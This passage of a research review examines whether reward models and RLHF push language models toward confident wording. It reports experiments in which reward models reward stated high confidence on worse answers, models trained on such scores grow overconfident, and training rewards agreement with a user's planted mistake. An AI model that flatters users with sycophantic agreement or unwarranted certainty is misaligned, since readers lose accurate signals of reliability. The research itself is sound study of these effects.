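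The timing suggests that RLHF changed the balance but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI released the three models separately and they may differ in more than their last stage of training. The Llama 2 chat models had been through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so their results don't establish which stage changed the balance. Two of the nine deployed models in the study, Llama 2 7B and Claude Instant, hedged more often than they used strengtheners.

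The comparison also leaves out plain statements, which readers see most often. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning or certainty, at most 5% of the deployed models' answers contained any hedge or strengthener. We can't tell from a shift in the balance between hedges and strengtheners at what point plain statements became so dominant.

### GPT-4's probabilities

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 shows that the model became less calibrated after post-training, the training that follows text prediction and that included RLHF. On a subset of a multiple-choice test, the base model's probabilities for the answer options closely matched its accuracy, with an expected calibration error of 0.007. After post-training, the error was 0.074.

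This can happen without any preference for a confident tone, although people often cite it as evidence that RLHF makes models overconfident. The probabilities were for option letters, which have no tone. Rewarding correct answers is enough to cause it. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to Port Vila being the capital of Vanuatu and 40% to Luganville. If it answers in those proportions, its expected accuracy is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. If it always answers "Port Vila", its expected accuracy is 60%. Training on correctness therefore pushes the probability of writing "Port Vila" towards 100%, although the model has no more evidence than before. The probability of writing an answer is then no longer a good measure of the probability the model assigns to that answer being correct.

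GPT-4's result shows that post-training can damage calibration, but not that a learned score rewarded confident wording or that GPT-4's prose became more assertive.

### Scoring the stated number

A more direct test puts a stated confidence in the text that the reward model scores. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) took nearly 3,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. They added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the end of each answer, choosing the number at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence. They also added an instruction to the prompt that asked for a 0 to 10 rating of confidence in the answer's "accuracy or helpfulness".

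The table shows some of the results, calculated from the published counts, excluding ties. In the second and third columns, the reward model compared two copies of the same answer that differed only in the number. In the last column, the worse answer had a high score and the better answer had a low one.

| Model used as scorer | Chose high confidence on the better answer (%) | Chose high confidence on the worse answer (%) | Chose the worse answer, no numbers (%) | Chose the worse answer, numbers against it reversed (%) |
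|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, Llama 3 8B | 97 | 87 | 8 | 59 |
| OpenRLHF, Llama 3 8B | 97 | 94 | 17 | 52 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 91 | 82 | 7 | 52 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 60 | 59 | 25 | 36 |
| UltraRM 13B | 56 | 55 | 32 | 34 |

One line at the end of an answer nearly cancelled, or even reversed, the first three models' usually reliable judgement of quality. ArmoRM went from choosing the worse answer in 8% of pairs to 59%. UltraRM was hardly affected. The size of the preference therefore depends heavily on the reward model, even within one experiment.

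Part of the preference may be reasonable. The confidence ratings were random, but a reward model can't detect that, and an answer its writer rates 2 out of 10 is usually poor. The rating could therefore be evidence of quality, as tone is. But a reward model that can identify a bad answer should favour low confidence on it, and ArmoRM favoured high confidence on the worse answers 87% of the time.

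However, the "worse" answers aren't necessarily wrong, because RewardBench includes advice and conversation, where the losing answer may only be less helpful. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks how to detail a car, and the losing answer sensibly describes washing, vacuuming, polishing and waxing. The researchers added "Confidence: 2" to it. Preferring a higher confidence score for that answer would not be a mistake, so the figure of 87% overstates how often ArmoRM rewarded unwarranted confidence.

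The instruction in the prompt also mattered. Without it, ArmoRM chose high confidence on the better answer 61% of the time instead of 97%, while the OpenRLHF model went only from 97% to 92%. Leng and colleagues describe the pattern without the instruction as similar but subtler. That is true of most of their models, but StableLM 2 12B reversed its preference and chose the low score about 60% of the time. A reward model that reacts strongly to a number when the prompt defines it as confidence may react much less to the same number in ordinary text.

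### What PPO did to stated confidence

Leng and colleagues first tested models that others had trained. They compared a Llama 3 8B model before and after RLHF with PPO, an algorithm that adjusts a language model to a reward model's scores. They also compared Tulu 2 7B before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The models were asked to rate their confidence on common-sense questions from 0 to 10. Their ratings varied before preference training and were mostly high after it.

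They then ran PPO themselves on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with 20,480 prompts and two versions of the training. In the plain version, they never asked the model for a confidence rating. In the other, they asked for one in a quarter of the single-turn prompts, and an unmodified reward model scored the answer and rating together. If the reward model's preference passes into the language model, the second version should raise stated confidence more.

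The table averages twelve results for each model, from six sets of questions answered both with and without written reasoning. The last column estimates the model's average stated confidence by adding its accuracy to its calibration error. The estimate is exact when a model is overconfident at every confidence level, because its calibration error then equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. If a model is underconfident at some levels, its true average is lower than the column shows.

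| Model and training | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) | Implied average confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before PPO | 54.9 | 38.7 | 93.6 |
| Llama, plain PPO | 59.2 | 35.5 | 94.7 |
| Llama, PPO with ratings scored | 58.8 | 40.3 | 99.2 |
| Mistral, before PPO | 58.5 | 36.9 | 95.4 |
| Mistral, plain PPO | 59.5 | 36.9 | 96.4 |
| Mistral, PPO with ratings scored | 59.6 | 37.3 | 96.9 |

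Leng and colleagues write that plain PPO worsened calibration, but their figures don't support this. Calibration error rose in only 11 of the 24 comparisons, and on average it fell for Llama, because the model became more accurate while its confidence barely changed.

Scoring the ratings made a clearer difference. Llama's stated confidence rose to almost 100%, with no gain in accuracy over plain PPO. On school mathematics without written reasoning, it got 10.46% of the answers right and had a calibration error of 89.54 points. These add up to 100, as they would if the model claimed full confidence in every answer. Its ratings also became less informative, with their average AUROC falling from 0.56 to 0.52, barely better than guessing.

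Mistral changed much less, probably because its training was gentler. Its penalty for drifting from the starting model began five times as high as Llama's, and its learning rate was a fifth of Llama's. Both settings would limit how much of the reward model's preference a language model picks up.

The best evidence that the score caused the change comes from a further run that kept the prompts for confidence ratings but replaced the reward model with one adjusted to favour low confidence on worse answers. Calibration error was lower than with the unmodified reward model in all 24 comparisons. A score's treatment of stated confidence can therefore pass into a model trained on it. However, this result covers only numerical ratings given in response to a prompt, in two small models now several generations old, and the same models might hedge their prose quite differently.

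### A reward for certainty words

The simplest way to test a preference for confident tone would be to reward only that tone. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) comes fairly close by including a reward based on a list of eleven expressions of certainty, such as "certainly", "definitely" and "no doubt". The reward is the share of the list that appears in the answer, capped at 0.5, so each expression adds about 0.09 and the sixth reaches the cap.

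A second reward encourages sycophancy, meaning here agreement with a user's mistake. Each training prompt states a wrong answer and asks the model whether it agrees. A reply gets 1 point for repeating the wrong answer or using a word of agreement, −1 for any word of disagreement, and 0.2 if it does neither. The table applies both rewards to replies to a user who believes the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville. Word counts ignore punctuation.

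| Reply | Agreement | Certainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it's definitely Luganville." | 1 | 0.18 | 1.18 |
| "I'm not sure, but I think it's Luganville." | 1 | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| "It's Luganville." | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| "It's definitely Port Vila." | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| "It's Port Vila." | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| "No, it's Port Vila." | −1 | 0 | −1.00 |

The second row shows a flaw in the word count. "Sure" is on the list, and the formula counts it even in "not sure", so this hedge scores higher than the plain statement.

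Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B on the sum of the two rewards with GRPO. This algorithm generates several replies to each prompt, four in this case, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all four replies agree with the user, they get the same agreement reward, and only their certainty words affect which ones are reinforced. The certainty reward may therefore have had some influence despite its small size. Sahoo also trained a control model with supervised fine-tuning on correct answers to the same trivia questions, then tested the starting model and both trained models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions.

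| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6 | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 53.9 | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 |
| Rewarded for agreement and certainty words | 54.9 | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 |

The differences are in the expected direction but are far too small to distinguish from chance. If the reward had no effect, differences at least this large would occur about 40% of the time (p = 0.38 against the starting model and 0.41 against the control). Sahoo acknowledges this and uses "calibration collapse" for the state the trend might lead to, not for the experiment's results.

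The training may have been too weak. Before it began, Qwen3-8B corrected the planted mistake in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo suggests that the model was resistant to the reward. The paper calls Qwen3-8B the base model, but it had already been through post-training, so the experiment can't show how this kind of reward would affect a model that had only been pretrained.

Even a large effect would have been hard to attribute to tone, because Sahoo rewarded the same model for agreement and for certainty. Seven of the eleven certainty expressions, such as "yes", "exactly" and "absolutely", also count as agreement. To separate the two, Sahoo would have needed to train one model only to agree and another only to use certainty words, with no word counting as both.

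The outcome measure is also a poor match for the reward. Sahoo measured the probabilities of the letters A to D before the model wrote anything. A model could learn to write "definitely" in every sentence without changing those probabilities. The result therefore doesn't show whether the reward made the model's prose more assertive, which is the most expected effect of rewarding certainty words.

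### Other sources of assurance

In the PPO experiments, most of the overconfidence was there before any preference training. Llama's stated confidence already averaged about 94%, while its accuracy was 55%. Training on scored ratings raised its confidence by a few more points.

Supervised examples could also be a source of confident wording, because a model that learns from assured answers will imitate their tone. The GPT-3 comparison is evidence against this as a general rule, since text-davinci-002 still used more hedges than strengtheners after supervised fine-tuning. But developers use different example answers. The Mistral model in the PPO experiments started from OpenHermes 2.5, whose developer had fine-tuned it mainly on text generated by GPT-4, which had itself been through RLHF. A preference that one model learned from its reward could therefore pass to another through examples,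 and the second model would appear overconfident before its own preference training.

Damani and colleagues found that calibration can also worsen when the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, not on stated confidence. In Leng and colleagues' plain PPO, the reward model didn't score confidence ratings either, and implied confidence rose by about one point in both models. Reinforcement learning may have some tendency to increase stated confidence whatever it rewards, but in Llama the increase was several times larger when the reward model scored the ratings.

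Pretraining text may explain why models often answer without hedging. Encyclopedias and textbooks mostly write "The capital is Port Vila" without adding how sure they are, and a model that learned from them would do the same. Base models were found to use more hedges than strengtheners, but that finding came mostly from prompts that asked for one or the other, so it doesn't conflict with this explanation. The influence of pretraining makes it harder to attribute every unhedged answer to learned scores. A reward model that penalises hedges could also preserve a habit the language model already had, in which case hedge counts would change little between before and after RLHF.

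### Current chatbots

Sadi and colleagues found in *Wrong with Confidence* that confident errors remain common in recent open-weight models. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found related problems in chatbots that the public uses, and reported them in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* in October 2026. It put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff marked repeated answers to 22 of the questions, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. The criteria, set out in Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, include transparency, which covers whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limitations.

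Many answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, they answered the same question inconsistently.

These errors needn't come from a preference for confident wording. A chatbot that is 99% confident in an outdated benefit rate represents its confidence accurately when it states the rate without a hedge. An answer that is true only in England needs the words "in England", and adding "I think" would not fix it. Inconsistent answers are better evidence of missing hedges, since a model that changes its answer when asked again may well have been unsure. But an answer can also change because the company updated the chatbot or because the chatbot, as some do,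 searched the web and found different information.

The Open Data Institute built a larger test of more than 22,000 questions and answers from UK government web pages to measure how often 11 models were right and how often they declined to answer. It reported that high variance and "long tails" undermine trust. Abstention counts don't show how a model words its doubt when it does answer.

Tests of finished products can't show what the scores used in training rewarded. A chatbot may omit a hedge because a reward model penalised hedges, because its example answers had none, or because its developer instructed it to be brief. The calibration and abstention figures in system cards, the documents developers publish with new models, have the same limit when they cover only the released model. GPT-4's two calibration figures are more informative because one was measured before post-training and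 the other after, but post-training changes many things at once. To isolate the score's effect, a developer would have to train the same model twice and change only how the score treats confidence, as Leng and colleagues did with Llama and Mistral.

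## Do models' words report their own confidence?

A model that writes "It's Port Vila" may be 99% sure or 60% sure. Counting hedges before and after training therefore can't show whether a model misstates its own confidence. Measuring that requires an estimate of the model's confidence in each answer and a way to compare it with the wording.

### Honesty and calibration

Honesty here means faithful wording, in which the certainty a model expresses matches its own confidence. Calibration means that this confidence matches how often the model is right. The table shows four invented models that each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Each model's confidence and wording stay the same across all its answers.

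| Model | Its confidence | Its wording | Faithful wording | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | "I'm 95% sure it's…" | Yes | No |
| B | 60% | "I'm certain it's…" | No | Yes |
| C | 60% | "I'm 60% sure it's…" | Yes | Yes |
| D | 95% | "I'm 60% sure it's…" | No | No |

Model A's wording matches its confidence, but that confidence is inaccurate, as when a chatbot confidently quotes an outdated benefit rate. Model B has accurate confidence that its wording doesn't convey.

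Model D fails both demands, yet its readers get exactly the right figure. A developer could produce such a model by training an overconfident one to understate its confidence until its words matched its accuracy. A test that compares wording only with correctness can't distinguish D from C. The difference doesn't matter to someone reading the answers to these 100 questions, but it could matter on new ones. If both models were only 30% confident on some new questions, C would report 30%, while D's wording might depend on habits it learned in training.

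### What the laboratories ask for

Anthropic wants its Claude models to be honest. One reason given in its constitution for them, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, is that people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them, "both about themselves and about the world". A hedged answer such as "Port Vila, but I'm not sure" tells people about both, because it gives a fact about the world and reports the model's confidence in it.

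In thezvi's summary, this honesty includes being truthful, calibrated, transparent, forthright, non-deceptive and non-manipulative. Model B has accurate internal estimates of how often it is right, but its answers express certainty anyway. That is compatible with calibration in the narrow sense, but it violates the requirements of transparency and non-deception.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behavior. The Spec's advice on uncertainty depends on the stakes and on whether the doubt would or should change what the user does. The word "should" covers users who would ignore a warning they ought to heed. Under this advice, a model that is 90% sure of a quiz answer could leave out its doubt, although strictly faithful wording would include it.

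The two companies' norms agree on Model B whenever its answers matter to someone. They may disagree about plain statements, which don't explicitly express confidence.

### What readers take from a plain statement

In the trivia game run by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on answers with plain openings about as often as on answers with strengtheners. The researchers had chosen some of the hardest capitals on a trivia site so that participants would have little but the wording to go on. But participants could only rely on the answer or look it up, so someone who takes a plain statement to have a 75% chance of being correct and someone who takes it to have a 99% chance may both rely on it. The game shows that plain statements and strengtheners lead to the same action, but not that they convey the same probability.

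Feedback helped people less after false confidence than after needless hedging. In two versions of the 50-round game, the agent's wording was misleading five times in the first 20 rounds and matched its accuracy after that. When the misleading answers were confident but wrong, players made the right choice 76% of the time in the early rounds and 86% later. When the misleading answers were hedged but right, players improved from 66% to 98%. Each version had only 25 players. The agent also spoke in strengtheners and hedges, so the result doesn't show how quickly people learn to discount a plain statement.

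Confident wording can also make readers less critical without making them feel more trusting. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI explanation of a moral judgement about an illustrated scenario. Most explanations contained a planted flaw: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers varied the tone by swapping words such as "might", "likely" and "definitely".

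| Tone | Reported an error (%) | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4 | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0 | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5 | 3.78 | 2.70 |

The first column seems to include explanations without a flaw, where reporting an error is a false alarm. People reported an error 39%, 69% and 66% of the time for the three kinds of flaw, and the average of 58% is well above any figure in the table. Confident wording may therefore have made people less inclined to report errors, whether or not there were any. That would mean they scrutinized the explanations less, but not necessarily that they were less able to find errors. The gap between hedged and neutral wording is small enough to be chance.

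People who missed a flaw trusted the system about as much as people who saw a flawless explanation (3.12 versus 3.23), while those who caught a flaw rated their trust at 1.99. A confident tone hardly changed users' answers about trust, so relying on those answers would have missed the effect of tone in this study.

An available answer can even override the reader's own doubt. For *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let participants decline to answer. They picked questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so following its advice was seldom a sensible way to save effort.

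In one experiment, people without access to AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could ask for its advice declined 3%. In another, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale while accuracy fell from 28% to 10%. Paying 10 cents for a right answer and deducting 10 for a wrong one made people ask for advice less often, but they still declined far fewer questions than people without AI. When the advice appeared automatically, the share of questions declined fell from 35% to 1%.

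Marcoccia and colleagues compared having AI advice with not having it, but didn't compare plain advice with hedged advice, so their experiments can't show how much of the effect came from tone. A hedged wrong answer might have reduced doubt nearly as much, simply by giving people something to write down. The experiments do show how much can depend on whether the model offers an answer at all.

### Is a flat answer at 60% misleading?

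One argument that a model's plain statements express confidence comes from the philosophy of language. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) draws on Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which listeners expect the strength of a claim to match the speaker's grounds for it. A librarian who says "It's Port Vila" invites you to believe that she knows. If she later admits that she was choosing between two towns, you would feel that she should have said so, even if Port Vila was right. Readers of chatbots seem to have the same expectation, since they rely on plain statements as if they expressed certainty. A model could easily signal doubt by adding "I think".

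The opposing argument is that a plain statement is just the ordinary form of an answer. Encyclopedias use plain statements throughout, and nobody takes each one as a claim to certainty. Zhou and colleagues found that chatbots seldom add words expressing doubt or certainty unless asked to. On this view, readers who know this can infer very little about a chatbot's confidence from a plain statement, so the statement doesn't misrepresent that confidence.

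Relying on an unhedged answer can also be the right decision. In the 50-round version of the trivia game, relying on a right answer earned 1 point, relying on a wrong one lost 1, and looking the answer up earned nothing. If the model's confidence is 60% and calibrated, relying on its answer earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, which is better than looking it up. If relying on a wrong answer lost 3 points, the average would be 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, and the unhedged wording would have led the player to make the worse choice. OpenAI's rule about stakes makes roughly this distinction.

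Plain statements are defensible if readers know that chatbots can write this way even when unsure, but the experiments suggest that most readers take such statements as near-certain. If a model is 60% confident and simply answers "It's Port Vila", the typical reader will therefore think it has stronger grounds than it does, even if relying on the answer is reasonable. This harms the reader only when a mistake would be serious enough to make checking worthwhile.

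A developer could make plain statements more informative by announcing when the model makes them, for example only when it is more than 75% confident. But readers may not respond to such a policy as intended. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser that either always gave advice or openly gave it only some of the time. Both advisers gave equally good advice, and the researchers chose at random when to withhold it. Participants who considered themselves experts accepted more of the selective adviser's advice, apparently because they found it less tiring to deal with. Other participants tended to accept less, although they may most need to know when an answer is reliable.

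Hedges can also affect how people read the unhedged answers around them. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle game, hedging a move lowered its apparent confidence by about 50 points. Unhedged moves also seemed 8 to 15 points less confident in versions of the game where other moves were hedged.

### How to compare wording with confidence

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* distinguishes three easily confused quantities: the confidence a model has, the confidence it expresses in words, and the confidence a reader perceives. Researchers usually estimate the last two with a single rating of decisiveness, a number from 0 to 1 for how sure a text sounds. The rater is often an AI judge given a few scored examples. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared their rater's scores with averaged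 human ratings of short texts and found a correlation of 0.88.

A single number hides disagreement among readers. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore represent the perceived confidence of a statement as a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and a larger α + β means closer agreement. A phrase with α = 6 and β = 4 and one with α = 60 and β = 40 both have a mean of 0.6. The standard deviation is about 15 percentage points for the first and 5 for the second, so the first would leave many readers with a probability far from 60%. (Yeh and colleagues also use the word "faithfulness", but their measure compares perceived confidence with whether the answer is right, so it would treat models C and D alike.)

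Estimating the model's confidence involves more choices. One method is to ask the same question ten times. If six answers name Port Vila, the estimate is 0.6. Another uses the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens, or pieces of words, in one answer. Suppose "Port Vila" takes three tokens, with probabilities of 0.62, 0.98 and 0.99. Their product, the probability of writing the whole name, is about 0.60. But longer answers have lower products whatever they claim, so Yeh and colleagues correct for length by taking the geometric mean:

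confidence = exp((log 0.62 + log 0.98 + log 0.99) / 3) ≈ 0.84

The same three probabilities give 60% or 84%, depending on the correction. Almost all of the model's uncertainty is in the first token, where it chooses between the towns, and averaging dilutes that uncertainty with two tokens that only finish the name.

Gani and colleagues compare wording with confidence by the formula

F = 1 − |D − C|

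where D is decisiveness, C is the model's confidence and F is the faithfulness of the wording, with 1 as a perfect match. The table applies it to the two estimates above. The decisiveness values are invented but plausible.

| Wording | D | F if C = 0.60 | F if C = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm certain it's Port Vila." | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| "It's Port Vila." | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| "It's probably Port Vila." | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
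| "I think it's Port Vila, but I'm not sure." | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

"Probably" is the most faithful wording under the first estimate and the plain statement is among the least faithful, but under the second estimate the plain statement is the most faithful. Anyone who calls a model's wording dishonest based on such a score is therefore assuming that the method used to estimate the model's confidence is accurate.

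Another problem is that averaging F over all statements can give a high score to a model whose wording never varies. Suppose a model writes 100 plain statements, 80 at 95% confidence and 20 at 40%. F is 1 for the first group and 0.45 for the second, so the average is 0.89. Researchers therefore often average within each confidence level first and then across levels, which lowers this model's score to about 0.73.

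Even that doesn't detect wording that ignores confidence. If a model's confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it writes everything with a decisiveness of 0.5, its average score is 0.75. A model that is moderately cautious about everything can therefore score in the 0.70s, so it is useful to also check whether decisiveness correlates with confidence.

### What the comparisons found

The best-known correlation between how assertive a model sounds and how certain it is is 0.064, reported in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had GPT-4 judge political statements true or false, explain its verdict and give an uncertainty score. They then used a version of GPT-4o, which they had fine-tuned on human ratings, to score how assertive the explanations sounded. A correlation this low would mean that an explanation's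 tone is almost no guide to how sure the model was.

That number is a poor summary of the study, mainly because of the texts used to calculate it. The paper's own table also gives it as 0.054, a small discrepancy. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each explanation to sound more assertive and less assertive, then mixed the rewrites with the originals. The rewriting changed the tone but not the certainty score, so it was bound to weaken the correlation. On the main dataset, without these rewrites, the correlation was 0.3, which is still weak but could reflect a real connection between tone and certainty.

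The study's "internal certainty" is also a number that GPT-4 stated when asked, which the researchers then rescaled to fit the model's accuracy. The study therefore compares two things the model wrote. A low correlation between them shows that the model's wording doesn't match its stated numbers, but not which of the two is closer to its confidence by any other measure.

Later studies asked whether particular phrases have stable meanings for a model. If a model consistently used "perhaps" where a person would say "almost certainly", readers could learn to interpret it. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* by measuring how often answers with each phrase were right, using seven models and seven sets of questions. A phrase's accuracy on some questions predicted its accuracy on others with an average error of about 8 percentage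 points within a set and about 18 points across sets. The ranking of phrases by accuracy also changed between sets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21.

These results concern correctness, so they can't establish that the models used the phrases inconsistently. Suppose a model says "fairly certain" whenever its confidence is about 80%, but is overconfident about medicine. Its "fairly certain" answers would then be correct less often on medical questions, even though the phrase always marked the same level of confidence. In most of the models, the accuracy of answers with a given phrase closely followed the model's overall accuracy on each set, as this explanation would predict.

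Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, compared models' wording with the models' own confidence rather than with correctness. They gave 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions from 11 datasets and told them to use a hedging phrase when uncertain. They estimated the confidence behind each sentence by generating more answers to the same question and counting how many didn't contradict it. They then averaged these estimates over all the sentences containing a phrase to get the phrase's typical confidence. For example, if a model used "I think" three times, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the phrase's typical confidence would be 0.8.

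The phrases differed little in the confidence they typically expressed. For GPT-5, the standard deviation of their typical confidences was 16% of the mean, so if the mean were 0.8, most phrases would stand for a confidence between about 0.67 and 0.93. The models' confidence in individual sentences varied more widely, generally ranging from 0 to 1. The phrases' meanings also shifted with the subject. When Liu and Cohan used a phrase's typical confidence to predict GPT-5's confidence in new sentences, they were off by an average of 11 percentage points within a dataset and 26 points across datasets.

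Most models seemed to keep their phrases in a consistent order across datasets, but much of that order came from the difference between hedging and not hedging, because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. The table shows the rank correlations between datasets with and without that category for the five models they highlight.

| Model | Plain statements included | Hedging phrases only |
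|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |

For four of the five models, a hedge is a fairly informative sign that the model is less sure, but the choice of hedge adds little. A different system prompt, which told models that they had good access to their own uncertainty, made their phrases even less distinct. These models had also been told to hedge when unsure. In ordinary use, plain statements are far more common, and Sadi and colleagues found that three-quarters of wrong answers carried no hedge.

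A model's wording can also understate its confidence. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports an example from DeepSeek-V3.1 as a failure of its own method, which reads confidence from wording. Asked repeatedly how to bring on a sneeze, the model consistently gave the correct answer, looking towards sunlight. But it added phrases such as "I think" and "not completely confident", so its wording suggested much more doubt than its repeated answers did.

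Bakhshi found a similar excess of caution in essays. Phrases that express uncertainty without naming any evidence or limit were twice as frequent in essays by language models as in essays by people. But the models' prompts included an instruction to engage honestly with uncertainty, which could explain much of the difference, and Bakhshi didn't estimate the models' confidence.

The clearest example of a change in tone alone comes from reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary chat models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on reasoning examples in mathematics and science. The table shows the results on graduate-level questions, with one confidence estimate from the model's internal states and another from its token probabilities.

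| Model | Decisiveness | Confidence, internal states | Confidence, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Llama, tuned for reasoning | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen, tuned for reasoning | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

Both models sounded much less sure after tuning. But Llama's confidence rose slightly by both estimates, and Qwen's rose by one and fell by the other, where the drop was much smaller than the drop in its decisiveness. The tuned models apparently learned the hesitations and self-corrections in the examples without the lower confidence those phrases normally express. However, the ratings cover the intermediate steps, so they don't show how sure the final answers sounded. A step like "Wait, let me check that" can be useful in solving a problem even when the model's confidence is high.

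How closely wording followed confidence also depended on how confidence was estimated. Over whole chains of reasoning, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with confidence from token probabilities but only 0.10 with confidence from repeated sampling. The higher figure may overstate the relationship. Token probabilities reflect how predictable the wording is, and a hesitant phrase may leave more ways to continue, so the wording itself could produce part of that correlation.

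### A failure to know or a failure to say

Some of the mismatch arises because models don't express the confidence they have. The models that Liu and Cohan tested answered some questions consistently and contradicted themselves on others, but their hedging barely reflected the difference. Tuning on reasoning examples changed how sure two models sounded by more than 30 points, while their estimated confidence moved much less. If the only problem were that models don't know how reliable they are, their wording and confidence should have moved together.

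But more faithful wording can't fix overconfidence, which is Model A's failure. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, a small DeepSeek reasoning model got 6.3% of the answers right. Its average confidence was between 0.65 and 0.73, depending on the estimate, and the average decisiveness of its wording was 0.68. On average, then, its wording matched its confidence almost perfectly, but both were far too high. These averages cover individual steps, and a model can be right to be confident in many steps of a solution that fails at one of them. Even so, a reader who relied on the tone would have badly overestimated how often the answers were right.

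An estimate from repeated answers describes how a model behaves over many runs, but the model writes each answer in a single run. A possibility between the two is therefore that the model has no usable information, while writing one answer, about what it would say in the others. A researcher comparing ten answers could then detect an inconsistency that the model could not. Gani and colleagues raise the related possibility that a model has no single underlying level of confidence for its words to report, since their three estimates disagree about the same text.

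Training can test whether a model has information about its own uncertainty that its wording doesn't reflect. If a model can learn to hedge more when its answers vary more between runs, and this carries over to subjects the training didn't cover, then the information was available in a single run and the untrained model wasn't using it.

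## How to test whether a score follows tone or warrant

Researchers who test how reward models and AI judges react to hedging usually add the hedges themselves. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers, Datta and Baitalik used a set of templates, and GPT-4o inserted common phrases for EMBER. None of these hedges expressed a writer's doubt. In PolyJudge-Uncertain, the researchers picked half the answers to be wrong, so no writer believed those answers.

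A test that adds hedges without regard to how sure the writer was can show that hedging lowers a score, but not that the score penalises calibrated hedging. For example, a scorer might penalise hedges on simple arithmetic but not on obscure birthdays. A test made up mostly of arithmetic would then show a heavy penalty on hedging, even though a model that hedged only when unsure would rarely incur it.

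Fein and colleagues split their results by whether the reward model had ranked the answers correctly. That comparison shows whether a hedge's effect on the score depends on the model's ability to identify the right answer, but it doesn't account for what the writer knew. To test whether a score follows tone or warrant, researchers also need to measure the writer's confidence in each answer.

### Crossing tone, correctness and confidence

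The test starts with a language model answering several thousand questions. Researchers mark each answer correct or incorrect, estimate the model's confidence in it (by repeated sampling, for example) and keep only the answers with high or low confidence. They then write each remaining answer in a plain and a hedged version and have the scorer rate both. Each version is plain or hedged, correct or incorrect, and high or low in confidence, which makes eight kinds of answer.

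Wrong answers in which the model is highly confident can be scarce. If the model is right 90% of the time when it is highly confident, it takes 1,000 high-confidence answers to find 100 wrong ones. But there are still enough to be useful. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results on realistic factual questions and finds that models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In most of these results, then, a randomly chosen wrong answer comes with more confidence than a randomly chosen right one 15–30% of the time.

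A regression can then separate the influences on the score:

score = m + aR + bT + cH + d(T × H) + e(T × R)

R is 1 if the answer is right, T is 1 if the wording is confident, and H is 1 if the writer's confidence is high. Each is otherwise 0. The constant m is the score of a wrong, hedged answer from a writer with low confidence. The coefficient b is the bonus for confident wording, and the interaction terms d and e let that bonus depend on the writer's confidence and on whether the answer is right.

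Subtracting the hedged version's score from the plain version's leaves a simpler formula:

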